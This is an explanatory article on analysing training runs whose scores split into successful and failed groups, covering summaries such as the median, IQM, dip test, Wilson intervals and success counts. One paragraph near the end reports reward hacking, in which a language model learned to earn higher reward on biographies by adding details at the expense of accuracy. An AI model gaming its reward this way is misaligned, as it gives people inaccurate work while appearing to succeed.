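When scores fall into two groups, the mean depends on the share of runs in each group as well as on how well each group performs. A change that raised Method A's success rate from 60% to 70% would raise its mean from 58 to 66, even though successful runs would still score 90 and failed ones 10.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in language models. Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models get larger, but published comparisons usually include only one training run at each size. Zhao and colleagues trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, with 200 seeds per size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs formed one cluster with high accuracy and another with low accuracy.

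As the models became wider or deeper, the most common score jumped abruptly. The share of runs above 20% accuracy and the average accuracy of those runs mostly rose gradually. The main exception was a sudden change between two and three layers, when successful runs first appeared. A researcher who trained one model per size could see a large jump at whichever size first produced a successful run, and another researcher using a different seed could see it at a different size.

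On a counting task, mean accuracy fell over some ranges of increasing model size because the larger models succeeded less often, even though the average accuracy of the successful runs kept rising. In reinforcement learning, changing the penalty weight can likewise make successful runs less frequent but better.

Models in the lower group have sometimes learned the wrong rule rather than nothing. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained models to turn statements into questions, using 80 seeds per configuration. The training examples fit both the correct grammatical rule and a shortcut based on word order, but the two rules gave different answers on the test sentences. Models with three layers clustered around 70% accuracy, so they applied neither rule consistently. Most models with six layers reached 100%, but some scored 0% because they applied the shortcut every time.

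Zhao and colleagues also tested a larger model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on multiple-choice questions. Repeating the full training would have taken too much compute, so they reset the last layers 80 times and continued training on a mixture of news and multiple-choice examples. With 5% multiple-choice examples, most runs scored near zero because they did not answer in the required format. With 10%, one group still scored near zero and another scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. With more than 20%, every run scored around 25% or higher. These runs shared most of their earlier training, so only the small models provide evidence from fully independent runs.

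### Different failures in the same lower group

Two runs with similarly bad scores may have failed for different reasons. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) trained nine language models with about 125 million parameters each, changing only the seed. Four of the nine were unusable.

The usable models had nearly identical scores. Their perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts new text, was between 19.00 and 19.65, while the other four models ranged from 21.6 to 39.5. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the usable models scored 25% to 27% and the others 0% to 21%. A grammar test separated the groups less clearly. The best of the other four scored about 80%, close to the usable models' range of 80.0% to 80.8%, so checking only a test that is easy to do well on can miss a failure that shows up on another measure.

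Oskin estimated how many independent directions, out of a possible 768, each layer's activity effectively used. In the usable models, this number was around ten in the middle layers and rose to 70 or more at the end. One failed model had between one and five in its early layers, while another had more than 130 in the middle. A third pattern among the failures was a nearly constant value of about three. In all four failed models, but in none of the usable ones, some layers pushed strongly away from the model's eventual answer.

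Oskin left failed runs unrepaired to measure how often they occurred, and used few of the usual techniques for stabilising training. The failure rate of four in nine therefore applies to this training recipe, and is imprecise even for that. Oskin cites an earlier study of the same model size and data in which about one run in ten diverged during the first 5% of training, a figure that excludes later divergence.

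DQN's failures also vary. In Cliff World, DQN can fail by getting stuck in a corner or by jumping off the cliff. In Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, Patterson and colleagues saw agents fly away from the landing site. Someone trying to improve Method A would need to know what its 12 failed runs have in common. More exploration might help agents that never found the reward, but it would not necessarily help those that found it and later collapsed.

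### Scores that hide or create a split

A short limit on episode length can make two groups of runs look like one. In Mountain Car, an agent typically loses a point for every step it takes to reach the top of the hill. Many versions of the task have a cut-off, which ends an episode after a fixed number of steps and returns the car to the start. Suppose 60% of agents reach the top in 150 steps and the other 40% never do. With a cut-off of 10,000 steps, the two groups score −150 and −10,000, and the mean is −4,090. With a cut-off of 200, they score −150 and −200, and the mean is −170. The groups are then only 50 points apart, and ordinary variation between runs could easily hide that gap.

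Patterson and colleagues demonstrated the effect by training EQRC, an algorithm that uses neural networks, on Mountain Car with cut-offs of 200, 500 and 10,000 steps. Shorter cut-offs made average performance look better and greatly reduced the measured variation between runs. Early versions of the task had no cut-off, and a later, widely used version introduced the 200-step one.

A cut-off also changes what the agent learns. Returning a stuck car to the start gives it another chance, which makes the task easier and may improve some runs. Patterson and colleagues recommend training for a fixed number of steps and using a large cut-off if one is necessary. A researcher who has to use a short cut-off can at least report how many episodes reached it.

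The opposite problem is a scoring rule that creates two groups out of results that vary continuously. If a robot arm succeeds whenever it stops within 5 cm of a target, a run that stops 4.9 cm away counts as a success and one that stops 5.1 cm away counts as a failure, even though the two are almost the same. Near such a boundary, noise in testing can determine whether a run counts as a success.

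Less obvious thresholds have a similar effect. Suppose a model has to get all 40 digits of a sum right, and errors in different digits are independent. A model that gets 90% of digits right solves only 1.5% of the sums. At 99% per digit it solves 67%, and at 99.9% it solves 96%. The scores of models with modest differences in per-digit accuracy could therefore cluster near 0% and 100%.

To check whether the all-or-nothing score explained the two clusters in their addition results, Zhao and colleagues replaced it with a continuous measure of the error on the worst digit in each answer. The runs still formed two clusters. They also found two groups in the multiple-choice experiment when they used the probability the model gave to the correct answer. By contrast, the distribution of general training loss across 80 runs had a single smooth peak, so runs with similar training loss could still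 differ sharply in one skill.

The commit-after-trial bandit also contains a threshold, because the agent chooses an arm according to whether a difference is above or below zero. But this threshold is part of the agent's behaviour and affects the next 9,950 steps, so a different scoring rule would not make the two groups disappear.

### Checking 30 runs for two groups

With 30 runs, it is best to start by plotting one dot per run next to a plot of all the learning curves. Patterson and colleagues also advise looking at individual runs. The curves can show whether the low runs were still improving when training ended. If they were, training them longer will show whether they are stuck or merely slow.

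Histograms need more care because their shape depends on the width of the bars. A single bar covering scores from 0 to 100 hides Method A's two groups, while bars 20 points wide show a clear gap between them. Very narrow bars produce gaps by chance. Method B's runs come from a single cluster, but if the bars were 2 points wide, the central ones would each contain about four runs, give or take two, and the plot could easily seem to have several peaks. A real separation should remain visible over a reasonable range of widths.

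A smoothed density curve has the same weakness. It replaces each run with a small bell curve, whose width is called the bandwidth, and adds the bell curves together. The SciPy function that Patterson and colleagues used to plot their DQN scores would use a bandwidth of about 20 for Method A by default. The plot would show two peaks, but at a score of 50, where no run finished, the curve would still be almost a quarter as high as the taller peak. At bandwidths above about 33, the two peaks would merge into one.

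Hartigan's dip test is a more formal check. It uses the cumulative curve, which gives the share of runs at or below each score. If scores have a single peak, this curve gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it. The dip is the largest vertical distance between the observed curve and the closest possible curve with that shape. Zhao and colleagues used the test on 80 runs of the multiple-choice experiment and obtained p < 0.001.

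For two tight, widely separated groups, the dip is about half the share of runs in the smaller one. Method A's dip is 0.4 / 2 = 0.2, well above the 5% critical value for 30 runs, which is about 0.09. Five runs in the smaller group would give 0.083 and six would give 0.10, so the test needs at least six to detect the split, and may need more if the groups are spread out. If 20% of a method's runs fail, 30 runs will include five or fewer failures about 43% of the time, and the test will then miss even a perfectly clean split.

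The dip test can also give false alarms when many runs have exactly the same score. Suppose an experimenter tests each agent on only five episodes, and 6 runs succeed in 60% of them, 15 in 80% and 9 in 100%. The scores have a single peak at 80%, but the dip is 0.15 because the test assumes that scores vary continuously. More test episodes would help. A quick check is to spread tied scores randomly across the gaps between possible values and repeat the test. The apparent split in this example would usually disappear, while Method A's would remain.

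Another approach is to fit the scores with one bell curve and then with a mixture of two, and compare the results. Two curves always fit at least as well, so the comparison has to penalise the extra complexity. A common choice is the Bayesian information criterion,

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L,

where k is the number of fitted quantities, n is the number of runs and L is the likelihood, which measures how well the model fits. Lower values are better. One curve has two fitted quantities, a mean and a width. Two curves of equal width have four: two means, the shared width and the share of runs in each group. With 30 runs, the mixture therefore has to improve ln L by more than ln 30, or about 3.4. If Method A's groups each had a standard deviation of 5, the improvement would be about 42.

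Less distinct groups are much harder to find. For an even split of 30 runs, the expected improvement is about 2 if the centres are three within-group standard deviations apart, and about 5 if they are four apart. The comparison would often miss a split at three standard deviations but usually find one at four. Both curves need the same width because otherwise one can shrink around a single run, which lets the likelihood grow without limit.

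The mixture comparison can point to two groups when the scores are only skewed. If most runs score around 80 and the rest trail off smoothly towards 20, two bell curves will probably fit better than one, because the second can cover the tail. That shows only that the scores do not follow one bell curve. The experimenter should also fit a skewed distribution with a single peak. The dip test is less prone to this error because it allows any shape with one peak.

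A few outliers are easy to miss. In PuddleWorld, a simple navigation task, about 5% of Patterson and colleagues' DQN runs did very badly. At that rate, ten runs have about a 40% chance of including at least one failure. Thirty runs have a 79% chance, but would include only one or two failures on average. The dip test cannot detect so small a group, and no test can reliably distinguish a separate cluster of two low runs from a long tail. It is better to investigate those runs individually and train more agents.

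### Repeating the test on new runs

A gap found by looking at the data is weaker evidence than one predicted in advance, because almost any small sample has gaps. Chen and colleagues faced this problem with their first 15 runs. Eight ended with a false share of 0.306 or less and seven with 0.512 or more. The edges of the empty interval were the scores of two runs, so the interval was bound to be empty in that sample.

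The 15 runs also contained less information than their number suggests. They came from five language models, each run with the same three seeds. A seed determined the topic and the false answer, so runs with the same seed tended to end in similar ways. If m models share each of s seeds and the correlation between runs with the same seed is ρ, the effective number of independent runs is

sm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

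Chen and colleagues estimated a correlation of about 0.69 from a related version of the experiment. At that correlation, 15 runs are equivalent to about four independent runs (15 / 3.75). They missed the correlation at first because, with only three seeds, the estimated effect of the seed was close to zero. Reinforcement-learning experiments have the same problem when several algorithms share a few seeds that also determine the maze or the starting position.

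For the retest, the researchers fixed the criteria and wrote the scoring program before collecting the data, then ran the same five models with 44 new seeds. Of the 220 runs, 39 finished at or below 0.306, 173 at or above 0.512, and 8 (3.6%) in between. If scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, 20.6% would fall in that middle interval. The researchers had set 10% as the maximum share in that interval that would support their claim.

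Ruling out an even spread is only weak evidence of two groups, since a single peak near 1 would also leave few runs in the middle. The stronger evidence is that runs were more common at the low end than in the middle, which a single peak near 1 would not produce. For every 0.1 of the scale, there were about 13 runs in the lower range and only 4 in the middle. Shared seeds mattered little for this result, because runs in the middle were rare for every seed.

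The proportions of the two groups were different in the retest. The first sample, fifteen runs on three topics, had split eight to seven, but in the second about four runs in five ended in the mostly false group. The first sample was enough to suggest that two groups existed, but not to estimate how often each occurred.

Chen and colleagues also disclosed two errors in their criteria. Their original plan defined the groups as scores below 0.10 and above 0.90, which did not match the claim they were testing. They say they corrected this before looking at the new results. Their scoring program also rounded the lower boundary from 0.30625 to 0.306, which put 10 runs in the middle instead of 8. Correcting the rounding made the result look slightly better, but the uncorrected figure of 4.5% was also well below the 10% limit.

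## Which summaries describe a split result

When a method's runs form two groups, which method looks better can depend on the summary used. In the constructed 30-run example, Method A's mean is 2 points below Method B's, but its median is about 30 points above. Neither the mean nor the median shows that 12 of Method A's runs failed.

### The median and the 5th percentile

The median is the middle score when the runs are sorted by score, or the midpoint of the two middle scores when the number of runs is even. Method A's 15th and 16th scores are both 90, so its median is 90. This is also the most common score, but the median would still be 90 with 14 failures or with none.

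The median can also change abruptly. With 15 failures it would be 50, a score no run achieved, and with 16 it would be 10. If Method A's true success rate is 60%, repeating the experiment would give a median of 90 about 82% of the time, 50 about 8% of the time and 10 about 10% of the time. The 95% bootstrap interval for the median therefore runs from 10 to 90.

The 5th percentile is 10 for Method A and about 50 for Method B. It shows how bad a failure can be but not how common failures are, since Method A would have the same value with any number of failures from 3 to 30.

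### The interquartile mean

The interquartile mean (IQM) is the mean of the middle half of the scores. A quarter of 30 is 7.5, so in practice the experimenter drops seven runs at each end and averages the other 16. For Method A, the seven lowest runs are all failures, which leaves five failures and 11 successes:

IQM = (5 × 10 + 11 × 90) / 16 = 65.

Other versions of the formula give different answers. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) keeps only whole runs, chosen by rank, which gives 65. Counting the two runs at the boundaries at half weight gives 66. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) defines the IQM as the mean of all scores from the first quartile to the third, inclusive. Method A's quartiles are 10 and 90, so this rule keeps all 30 runs and gives 58, the ordinary mean. With tied scores, a report needs to state which version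 it used.

If no more than about a quarter of the runs fail, the IQM excludes every failure. The table shows how each summary changes with the number of failures when successful runs score 90 and failed runs score 10.

| Failed runs out of 30 | Mean | Median | IQM | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82 | 90 | 90 | 10 |
| 7 | 71.3 | 90 | 90 | 10 |
| 12 (Method A) | 58 | 90 | 65 | 10 |
| 16 | 47.3 | 10 | 45 | 10 |
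| 23 | 28.7 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Between 7 and 23 failures, each extra failure lowers the IQM by 5 points but the mean by only 2.7. The IQM is therefore less stable than the mean for a result like Method A's. The IQM's 95% bootstrap interval is 40 to 90, compared with 44.7 to 71.3 for the mean.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) used the IQM over nine seeds per task because some results were heavy-tailed or bimodal. It dropped the two best and two worst seeds and averaged the other five. This sensibly limits the effect of one run with an enormous negative return, but if two of the nine runs had failed, the average would have excluded both. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trims the top and bottom quarters at every time step of a learning curve, so a group of failed runs could be missing from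 the entire curve.

### Few runs on many tasks

The IQM became popular in reinforcement learning as a way to summarize scores across many games, which is a different problem from describing a split result. Researchers often test an algorithm on dozens of Atari games but run it only three to ten times per game, because even five runs on each of more than 50 games can take over 1,000 days of GPU time. They then summarize the results with one number, usually the mean or median across games. A few games with huge scores can dominate the mean, while the median can stay the same even if the algorithm scores zero on nearly half the games.

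In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues rescale each game's scores so that random play gets 0 and an average human gets 1. They then pool the scores from all the games and take the IQM. With 26 games and ten runs per game, the IQM drops the 65 lowest and 65 highest scores and averages the other 130.

To test this, they trained each of five algorithms 100 times on 26 games and drew smaller samples from the results. The median was still very uncertain with 50 runs per game, while the IQM had much narrower confidence intervals. With the median, it took about 25 runs per game to detect a 25% improvement reliably and about 100 to detect a 10% improvement, and with the IQM it took far fewer.

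Agarwal and colleagues calculate their intervals with a stratified bootstrap, which resamples the runs separately within each game. Every resample has as many runs per game as the original experiment. The intervals were reliable with ten runs per game but too narrow with three.

On a single task with few runs, there are fewer results for the bootstrap to resample. Three runs of Method A would all have the same outcome about 28% of the time. Every resample would then be identical, and the interval would have zero width.

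Patterson and colleagues object to using the IQM on a single task. Their DQN agents occasionally failed catastrophically in nearly every environment they tested, and trimming those runs would hide a weakness of the algorithm. They note that biologists commonly exclude animals that perform badly, but have identified genes that cause this. Reinforcement-learning researchers have no comparable reason to discard a run. Patterson and colleagues also warn against choosing the IQM only because it needs fewer runs.

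Patterson and colleagues do accept the interquartile mean (IQM) for comparisons across tasks. Pong is nearly trivial for a modern agent and Montezuma's Revenge is nearly impossible without prior knowledge, so both can distort an average. Patterson and colleagues, who corresponded with the IQM's proponents, say it was originally meant for comparisons across tasks.

That defence only partly works, because the pool consists of runs rather than tasks, and trimming can still remove failed runs on an important task. In *SUN* (2026), which compares exploration methods, one method ranked second by IQM but fifth by median because it collapsed on some seeds of the two hardest mazes. The IQM trimmed the collapsed runs, but researchers usually calculate this kind of median from each task's average, which those runs lower.

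### Performance profiles

A performance profile keeps much more of the information. For every possible score τ, it gives the share of runs that scored higher:

profile(τ) = (number of runs scoring above τ) / (total number of runs).

Method A's profile is 100% for scores below 10, 60% from 10 up to 90, and zero from 90 up. The height of the middle stretch is the share of successful runs, and its length is the gap between the successful and failed runs' scores. Method B's profile falls smoothly from 100% to zero between 45 and 75.

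The median is the score at which the curve crosses 50%. If scores cannot be negative, the area under the curve is the mean, which for Method A is 10 × 1 + 80 × 0.6 = 58. The two methods' curves cross at about 58. Method B is more likely to exceed thresholds from 10 up to that point, and Method A is more likely to exceed thresholds from there up to 90.

Agarwal and colleagues average the profiles over all tasks, which makes a split harder to interpret. A flat stretch at 60% could mean that 60% of runs succeed on every task, or that all runs succeed on 60% of the tasks and fail on the rest. A separate profile for each task would distinguish the two cases. This matters for their own data because the score distributions for most of the 26 games were skewed, heavy-tailed or multi-peaked.

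They also propose the optimality gap, the average amount by which runs fall short of a target, counting runs that exceed it as zero. With a target of 60, the gap is 20 for Method A and about 2.4 for Method B. With a target of 90, the gaps are 32 and 30. This measure counts failed runs in full, but the comparison between methods depends heavily on the target.

### Counting successful runs

A success fraction is the share of runs that meet a criterion fixed in advance, such as a pass mark. Method A's success fraction is 18 out of 30, or 60%, for any pass mark above 10 and up to 90. Method B's depends on the pass mark, since about 29 of its runs would reach 50 and none would reach 80.

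*RLDISCOVER* (2026), which uses language models to devise new learning algorithms, shows why a count of successes can be clearer than a mean. On the hill-climbing task Mountain Car, each run either solved the task with a score of about −130 or failed with exactly −200. One new algorithm averaged −178.6 over three seeds, two of which failed, but −144.9 over ten. A reader who saw only the second average could think that all ten runs solved the task slowly. The paper also reports eight successes in ten runs, compared with none in ten for the baseline.

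A count from a sample needs an interval too. The simplest formula calculates the standard error from the observed share p̂:

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

For 18 successes in 30 runs, the normal approximation gives a reasonable 95% confidence interval of 42% to 78%. But for 30 successes in 30 runs it gives 100% to 100%, even though 30 runs can't show that failure is impossible.

The Wilson interval avoids this by calculating the standard error from the true success rate p. It contains every value of p that satisfies

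|p̂ − p| ≤ z√(p(1 − p)/n),

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Solving for p gives the two limits:

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

For Method A, p̂ is 0.6 and n is 30, so the limits are (0.664 ± 0.187) / 1.128, or 0.42 and 0.75. The 30 runs are therefore compatible with a failure rate anywhere from 25% to 58%.

The Wilson interval suits small samples because it never extends below 0% or above 100%, and its width is never zero. Its midpoint is about the share you would get by adding two successes and two failures to the data, which is slightly closer to 50% than the observed share. If all n runs succeed, the lower limit is n/(n + z²), which is 72% for ten runs and 89% for 30. A common alternative, the Clopper–Pearson interval, guarantees at least 95% coverage but is wider, at 41% to 77% for Method A.

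The Wilson interval for a success rate is usually lopsided. *Reinforcement learning enabled turnkey soliton generation in a 4H-SiC microresonator* (2026) compares ways of making a tiny optical device produce a stable pulse of light. One fixed voltage sweep worked in 39 of 50 attempts, or 78%, with a Wilson interval of 64.8% to 87.2%. The interval extends 13 points down but only 9 points up because 78% is closer to 100% than to 0%. These were attempts to start the pulse, not training runs.

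Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*, counted both episodes and training runs. In their simulated medical task, an agent moves around a grid, and visiting certain gene sites in the right order permanently switches the patient to a recovery phase. They trained each algorithm with 50 seeds. Agents trained with plain Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated returns and here did not track progress through the sequence, triggered recovery in 42.2% of all test episodes.

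That percentage could come from 50 mediocre agents or from a mixture of good and useless ones. Counting seeds is more informative. 25 of the 50 agents triggered recovery in most of their episodes, while 16 did so in at most 15%. The Wilson interval for 25 out of 50 is 37% to 63%. With the researchers' own method, all 50 seeds succeeded, which gives an interval of 92.9% to 100%, so the true failure rate could still be as high as about 7%.

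The count can also depend on when training stops. With a DQN agent that could see its last four observations, 39 of the 50 seeds fell from at least 90% success to 20% or less during the last 20 of 501 tests. Corazza and colleagues smoothed each seed's results over time before counting. Without smoothing, many of these agents could have counted as successes or failures depending on when the final test took place.

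### The level within each group

A success fraction does not show how well the successful runs did, so a report should also give the means of the successful and failed runs. For Method A, these are 90 and 10.

Group means can mislead if the number of runs in each group isn't reported. An algorithm that succeeds once in 30 runs can have an excellent average among its successes. Group means also don't establish that two groups exist. If an experimenter divided Method B's single cluster at its mean of 60, the two halves would average about 55 and 65, even though no gap separates the runs in one half from those in the other.

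### A penalty for unreliability

Some users would accept a lower average in return for consistent results. Flageat, Lim and Cully (2023), in *Beyond Expected Return*, give the example of a breakfast-making robot. One policy cooks a superb breakfast 85% of the time and burns the eggs the other 15%, or about once a week. Another always cooks a slightly worse breakfast than the first policy's superb one. The two policies have equal expected returns, but most people would probably choose the consistent one.

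They propose ranking policies by a lower confidence bound:

LCB = average performance − α × spread.

The user chooses α, which sets how much average performance to give up for less spread. At α = 0, the score is the average. Despite its name, the score is not the lower end of a confidence interval for the mean, because the spread does not shrink as more results are added.

The measure was designed for repeated test episodes of one trained policy, where variation comes from noise in the environment. Flageat and colleagues tested each policy 256 times on simulated walking and running tasks. In one test with a four-legged robot and random starting positions, SAC scored 7,269 at α = 0 and an evolution strategy, which learns by trying random changes to a policy, scored 5,306. At α = 2,000 the order reversed, with SAC at 3,646 and the evolution strategy at 4,627. But α = 2,000 is an extreme preference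 because it means giving up 2,000 points of average return to reduce the spread by one point.

The same formula can score a set of training runs, but the result depends heavily on the measure of spread. By default, Flageat and colleagues use the median absolute deviation, which is the median of the scores' distances from their median. For Method A, 18 of these distances are 0 and 12 are 80, so the median absolute deviation is 0. Method A therefore looks perfectly consistent, and its LCB stays at 58 however large α is.

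Method B's median absolute deviation is about 4, so at α = 1 its LCB is about 56. Penalizing spread more heavily, which is meant to favor reliability, has put the method with 12 failures ahead. The median absolute deviation has the same weakness in the breakfast robot example, because burning the eggs 15% of the time would barely change it.

With the standard deviation instead, Method A scores 18.1 and Method B scores 54 at α = 1. Flageat and colleagues also tried the standard deviation and the interquartile range, and found similar trends in their experiments. But the interquartile range of a split result can also be 0 when fewer than a quarter of the runs fail.

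### Naming what each run did

A score of 10 does not show what went wrong. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, labelled each training run by its behaviour. In the main task, an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agent also has three artificial needs that grow over time, and it earns extra reward for relieving them by seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors.

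The labels follow fixed rules, applied in order:

- A run solves the task if its success rate averages at least 90% over the last tenth of the training log.
- It farms if it repeats rewarded events, such as dropping the key and picking it up again, more than five times per episode.
- It prolongs if its median episode lasts until the time limit.
- Any other run fails.

In one configuration, 11 of 20 runs solved the task and the other nine farmed. The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the share that solved it is 32% to 77%. A success fraction would have shown the same split, but labeling the unsuccessful runs as farming also shows that those agents had learned a specific habit.

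Farming helps to explain the failures. No runs farmed when needs grew by 1/160 per step, but 4 of 20 did at 1/60, 9 at 1/40 and 18 at 1/30. When Metoyer switched off a PPO option that rescales the learning signal within each small batch of data, all 20 runs at 1/40 solved the task. Metoyer also checked farming agents on 200 room layouts, and they always earned less reward than the best solution found for that layout.

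The rules sometimes mislabelled runs. In another experiment, agents could press a button that reset all their needs, and only 2 of 80 runs solved the task, compared with 71 of 80 without the button. In two of the four configurations with the button, the rules labelled 38 of 40 runs as farming. Metoyer rejects those labels because the agents had never learned the task and behaved almost at random. In an episode of over 600 steps, such an agent can easily pick up the key more than five times by accident.

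The same rule had mislabelled runs in two earlier experiments. In one, it classed all ten runs as farming, but replays showed that the agents were prolonging episodes instead.

The label for overusing the reset button had a similar flaw. It applied to any run in which the agent pressed the button more than five times per episode. All 80 runs met that threshold, but an agent acting at random would press the button about 91 times in a full-length episode. When needs grew slowly, the trained agents pressed it less often per step than a random agent would. Metoyer concludes that the label mostly reflects episode length and prefers to measure presses per step.

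From the third round of experiments on, Metoyer wrote down the rules and predictions before training and recorded a digital fingerprint of the file. This prevents a researcher from adjusting the rules to suit the results, but the rules may still be wrong. Watching replays of a few runs from each category is a useful way to check them.

### A minimal report for a split result

A report on a split result should plot every run's score and state how many runs are in each group, with an interval. It should also give the typical score within each group, the rule for success and when the experimenters fixed that rule. For the constructed Method A, the text could be:

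> Of 30 independent training runs, 18 succeeded (60%; 95% Wilson interval 42% to 75%). Successful runs scored 90 and failed runs scored 10. Before training, we defined success as a final score of at least 80. The figure shows all 30 scores.

The mean and its confidence interval can follow if readers need them. If scores vary within a group, the report should give their range or standard deviation as well as their mean. It should count any runs between the groups separately, because assigning them to either group would make the split look cleaner than it is. If the experimenters have watched the failed runs, a sentence on what the agents did will help anyone who wants to fix the failures.

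If experimenters notice the split only after training and choose the pass mark then, they should say so and show how the count changes with other reasonable pass marks. For Method A, every pass mark from 11 to 90 gives 18 successes, so choosing it late would not change the count. If moving the pass mark by a few points changes the count substantially, the scores near it are not clearly separated, and the plot describes the results better than the success fraction does.

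## What a split result says about which method is better

Before comparing two methods, a researcher needs to choose a target quantity, which is the property to estimate for each method, such as its mean score or its chance of success. In the constructed 30-run example, Method A is better on some target quantities and Method B on others.

| Target quantity | Method A | Method B | Better in these runs |
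|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 58 | 60 | B by 2 |
| Median score | 90 | about 60 | A by about 30 |
| 5th percentile | 10 | about 50 | B by about 40 |
| Chance of beating a random run of the other method | 60% | 40% | A |
| Chance of scoring at least 40 | 60% | 100% | B |
| Chance of scoring at least 80 | 60% | 0% | A |
| Expected best score of three runs | 84.9 | about 65 | A |

### Why both methods can win

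The difference between the means is 58 − 60 = −2. The two sets of runs are independent, so the standard error of the difference is

√(7.28² + 1.10²) ≈ 7.36.

Colas and colleagues recommend Welch's method for comparing two algorithms because it allows them to have different spreads. It multiplies the standard error by a value from Student's t distribution with ν degrees of freedom, where

ν = (a + b)² / [a²/(n_A − 1) + b²/(n_B − 1)], with a = s_A²/n_A and b = s_B²/n_B.

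Here ν is about 30, close to the 29 that Method A would have by itself, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from Method A. The multiplier is 2.04, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from −17 to 13.

The probability of improvement is the chance that a random run of one method beats a random run of another, with ties counting half. Method A's 18 successes beat every run of Method B, and its 12 failures lose to every run. Method A therefore wins 540 of the 900 possible pairs, or 60%. It wins by about 30 points and loses by about 50, so the average difference is

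0.6 × 30 − 0.4 × 50 = −2.

Method A wins more often but has the lower mean because its losses are bigger than its wins. It has the higher median because more than half of its runs succeed. Method B has the higher 5th percentile because that depends only on the worst runs, and Method A's worst runs are worse.

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, advise against declaring a winner from average performance alone; the new method should also have a high enough probability of winning in a single run. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* found that for several claimed improvements on Procgen, a set of 16 video games, this "probability of improvement" was only 50–70%. It also points out that the measure ignores the size of a gain. A method that is reliably 1% better gets the same probability as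 one that is reliably twice as good.

Probability of improvement can also fail to rank methods. Suppose Method C scores 95 in 40% of its runs and 20 in the rest. It beats Method A in 64% of pairs (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4), because it wins whenever it scores 95 and also when it scores 20 and Method A fails. Method B beats Method C in 60% of pairs, and Method A beats Method B in 60%, so each method beats one of the others and loses to the other. Means can't form such a loop, because a method's mean is the same whichever method it is compared with.

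One method stochastically dominates another if it has at least as high a chance of exceeding any given score, and a higher chance for some scores. It is then better on every quantity in the table. The performance profiles of Methods A and B cross at about 58, so neither dominates. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* reports that dominance is rare on benchmarks with many tasks. On Atari games, its ranking of algorithms by median differed from its ranking by IQM. The IQN algorithm was more likely than Rainbow to exceed high scores and less likely to exceed low ones.

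The 30 runs support some of the results in the table much more firmly than others. Method A's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%. Across that range, its expected best score of three runs is between 75 and 89, well above Method B's 65. Its 5th percentile stays at 10, so Method B keeps its advantage on that measure. But Method A's mean ranges from 44 to 70, and its median drops to 10 if fewer than half of its runs succeed, so a new experiment could easily reverse the comparisons of mean and median.

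### Choosing a target quantity for a particular use

Suppose a team can do only one training run and has to use the resulting agent. If a score of 10 would be a disaster, the team should compare the methods' lower tails and choose Method B, because all 30 of its runs scored at least 45. But if an agent is useful only when it scores at least 80, the team should choose Method A, because none of Method B's runs reached 80.

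A team that can train three agents and keep the best is in a different position. All three of Method A's runs fail with probability 0.4³, or 6.4%, so the expected best score is

10 + 80 × (1 − 0.4³) = 84.9.

If Method B's scores are normally distributed, the best of three runs is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, or about 65 (60 + 0.85 × 6). Method A is ahead even with two runs, with an expected best score of 77 against Method B's 63. Variation between runs is a disadvantage for someone who must accept the first result, but it helps someone who can discard the bad runs.

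This advantage depends on being able to recognise the best agent. Suppose the team has a quick check that passes every good agent but also some failed ones, and it picks at random among the agents that pass. With three runs, Method A's expected score is 76.7 if the check passes a quarter of the failed agents and 69.5 if it passes half. Method A stays ahead of Method B's 65 until the check passes about two-thirds of the failed agents. If the check passes all of them, Method A's expected score falls back to 58.

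A misleading signal is worse than a useless one, and reward is at particular risk of being misleading when a model learns to collect it without doing the intended task, which is called reward hacking. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a language model to write short biographies, and it learned to earn a higher overall score by adding many details at the expense of accuracy. Someone who trained several such models and kept the one with the highest reward could easily keep one with this fault.

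If the signal always ranked Method A's failures above its successes, the team would get a good agent only when all three runs succeeded, which has a probability of 0.6³, or about 22%. The expected score would be 27. Method B would be much safer with a signal that always picked the worst run, since the worst of three runs averages about 55. A team that plans to select among runs should therefore test the agents on something other than the reward they trained on.

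### Why overlapping intervals do not show equivalence

Method A's 95% interval for the mean, 43.1 to 72.9, contains the whole of Method B's, 57.8 to 62.2. A reader might reason as follows:

1. The intervals overlap, so the experiment found no difference between the means.
2. The experiment found no difference, so the means are equal.
3. The means are equal, so the methods are equivalent.

None of these steps is valid. Two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the means is clear. Suppose another method has 30 runs with a mean of 64 and the same standard deviation as Method B, 6. Its interval is 61.8 to 66.2, which overlaps Method B's, but the Welch interval for the difference is 0.9 to 7.1, which excludes zero. Each mean has a margin of error of 2.24, so the intervals overlap whenever the means differ by less than the sum of the margins, 4.48. The margin for the difference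 is only 3.1, because two independent errors are rarely both large and in opposite directions. A researcher comparing two methods should therefore calculate an interval for the difference.

The opposite mistake is to treat intervals that barely overlap as proof of a difference. Colas and colleagues ran two algorithms with the same true performance on the running task HalfCheetah, using five seeds each. The algorithms' intervals hardly overlapped, Welch's test gave p = 0.031, and the bootstrap interval for the difference was 259 to 1,564. Even a test that works perfectly will produce a false alarm like this in about one in 20 comparisons of equal methods.

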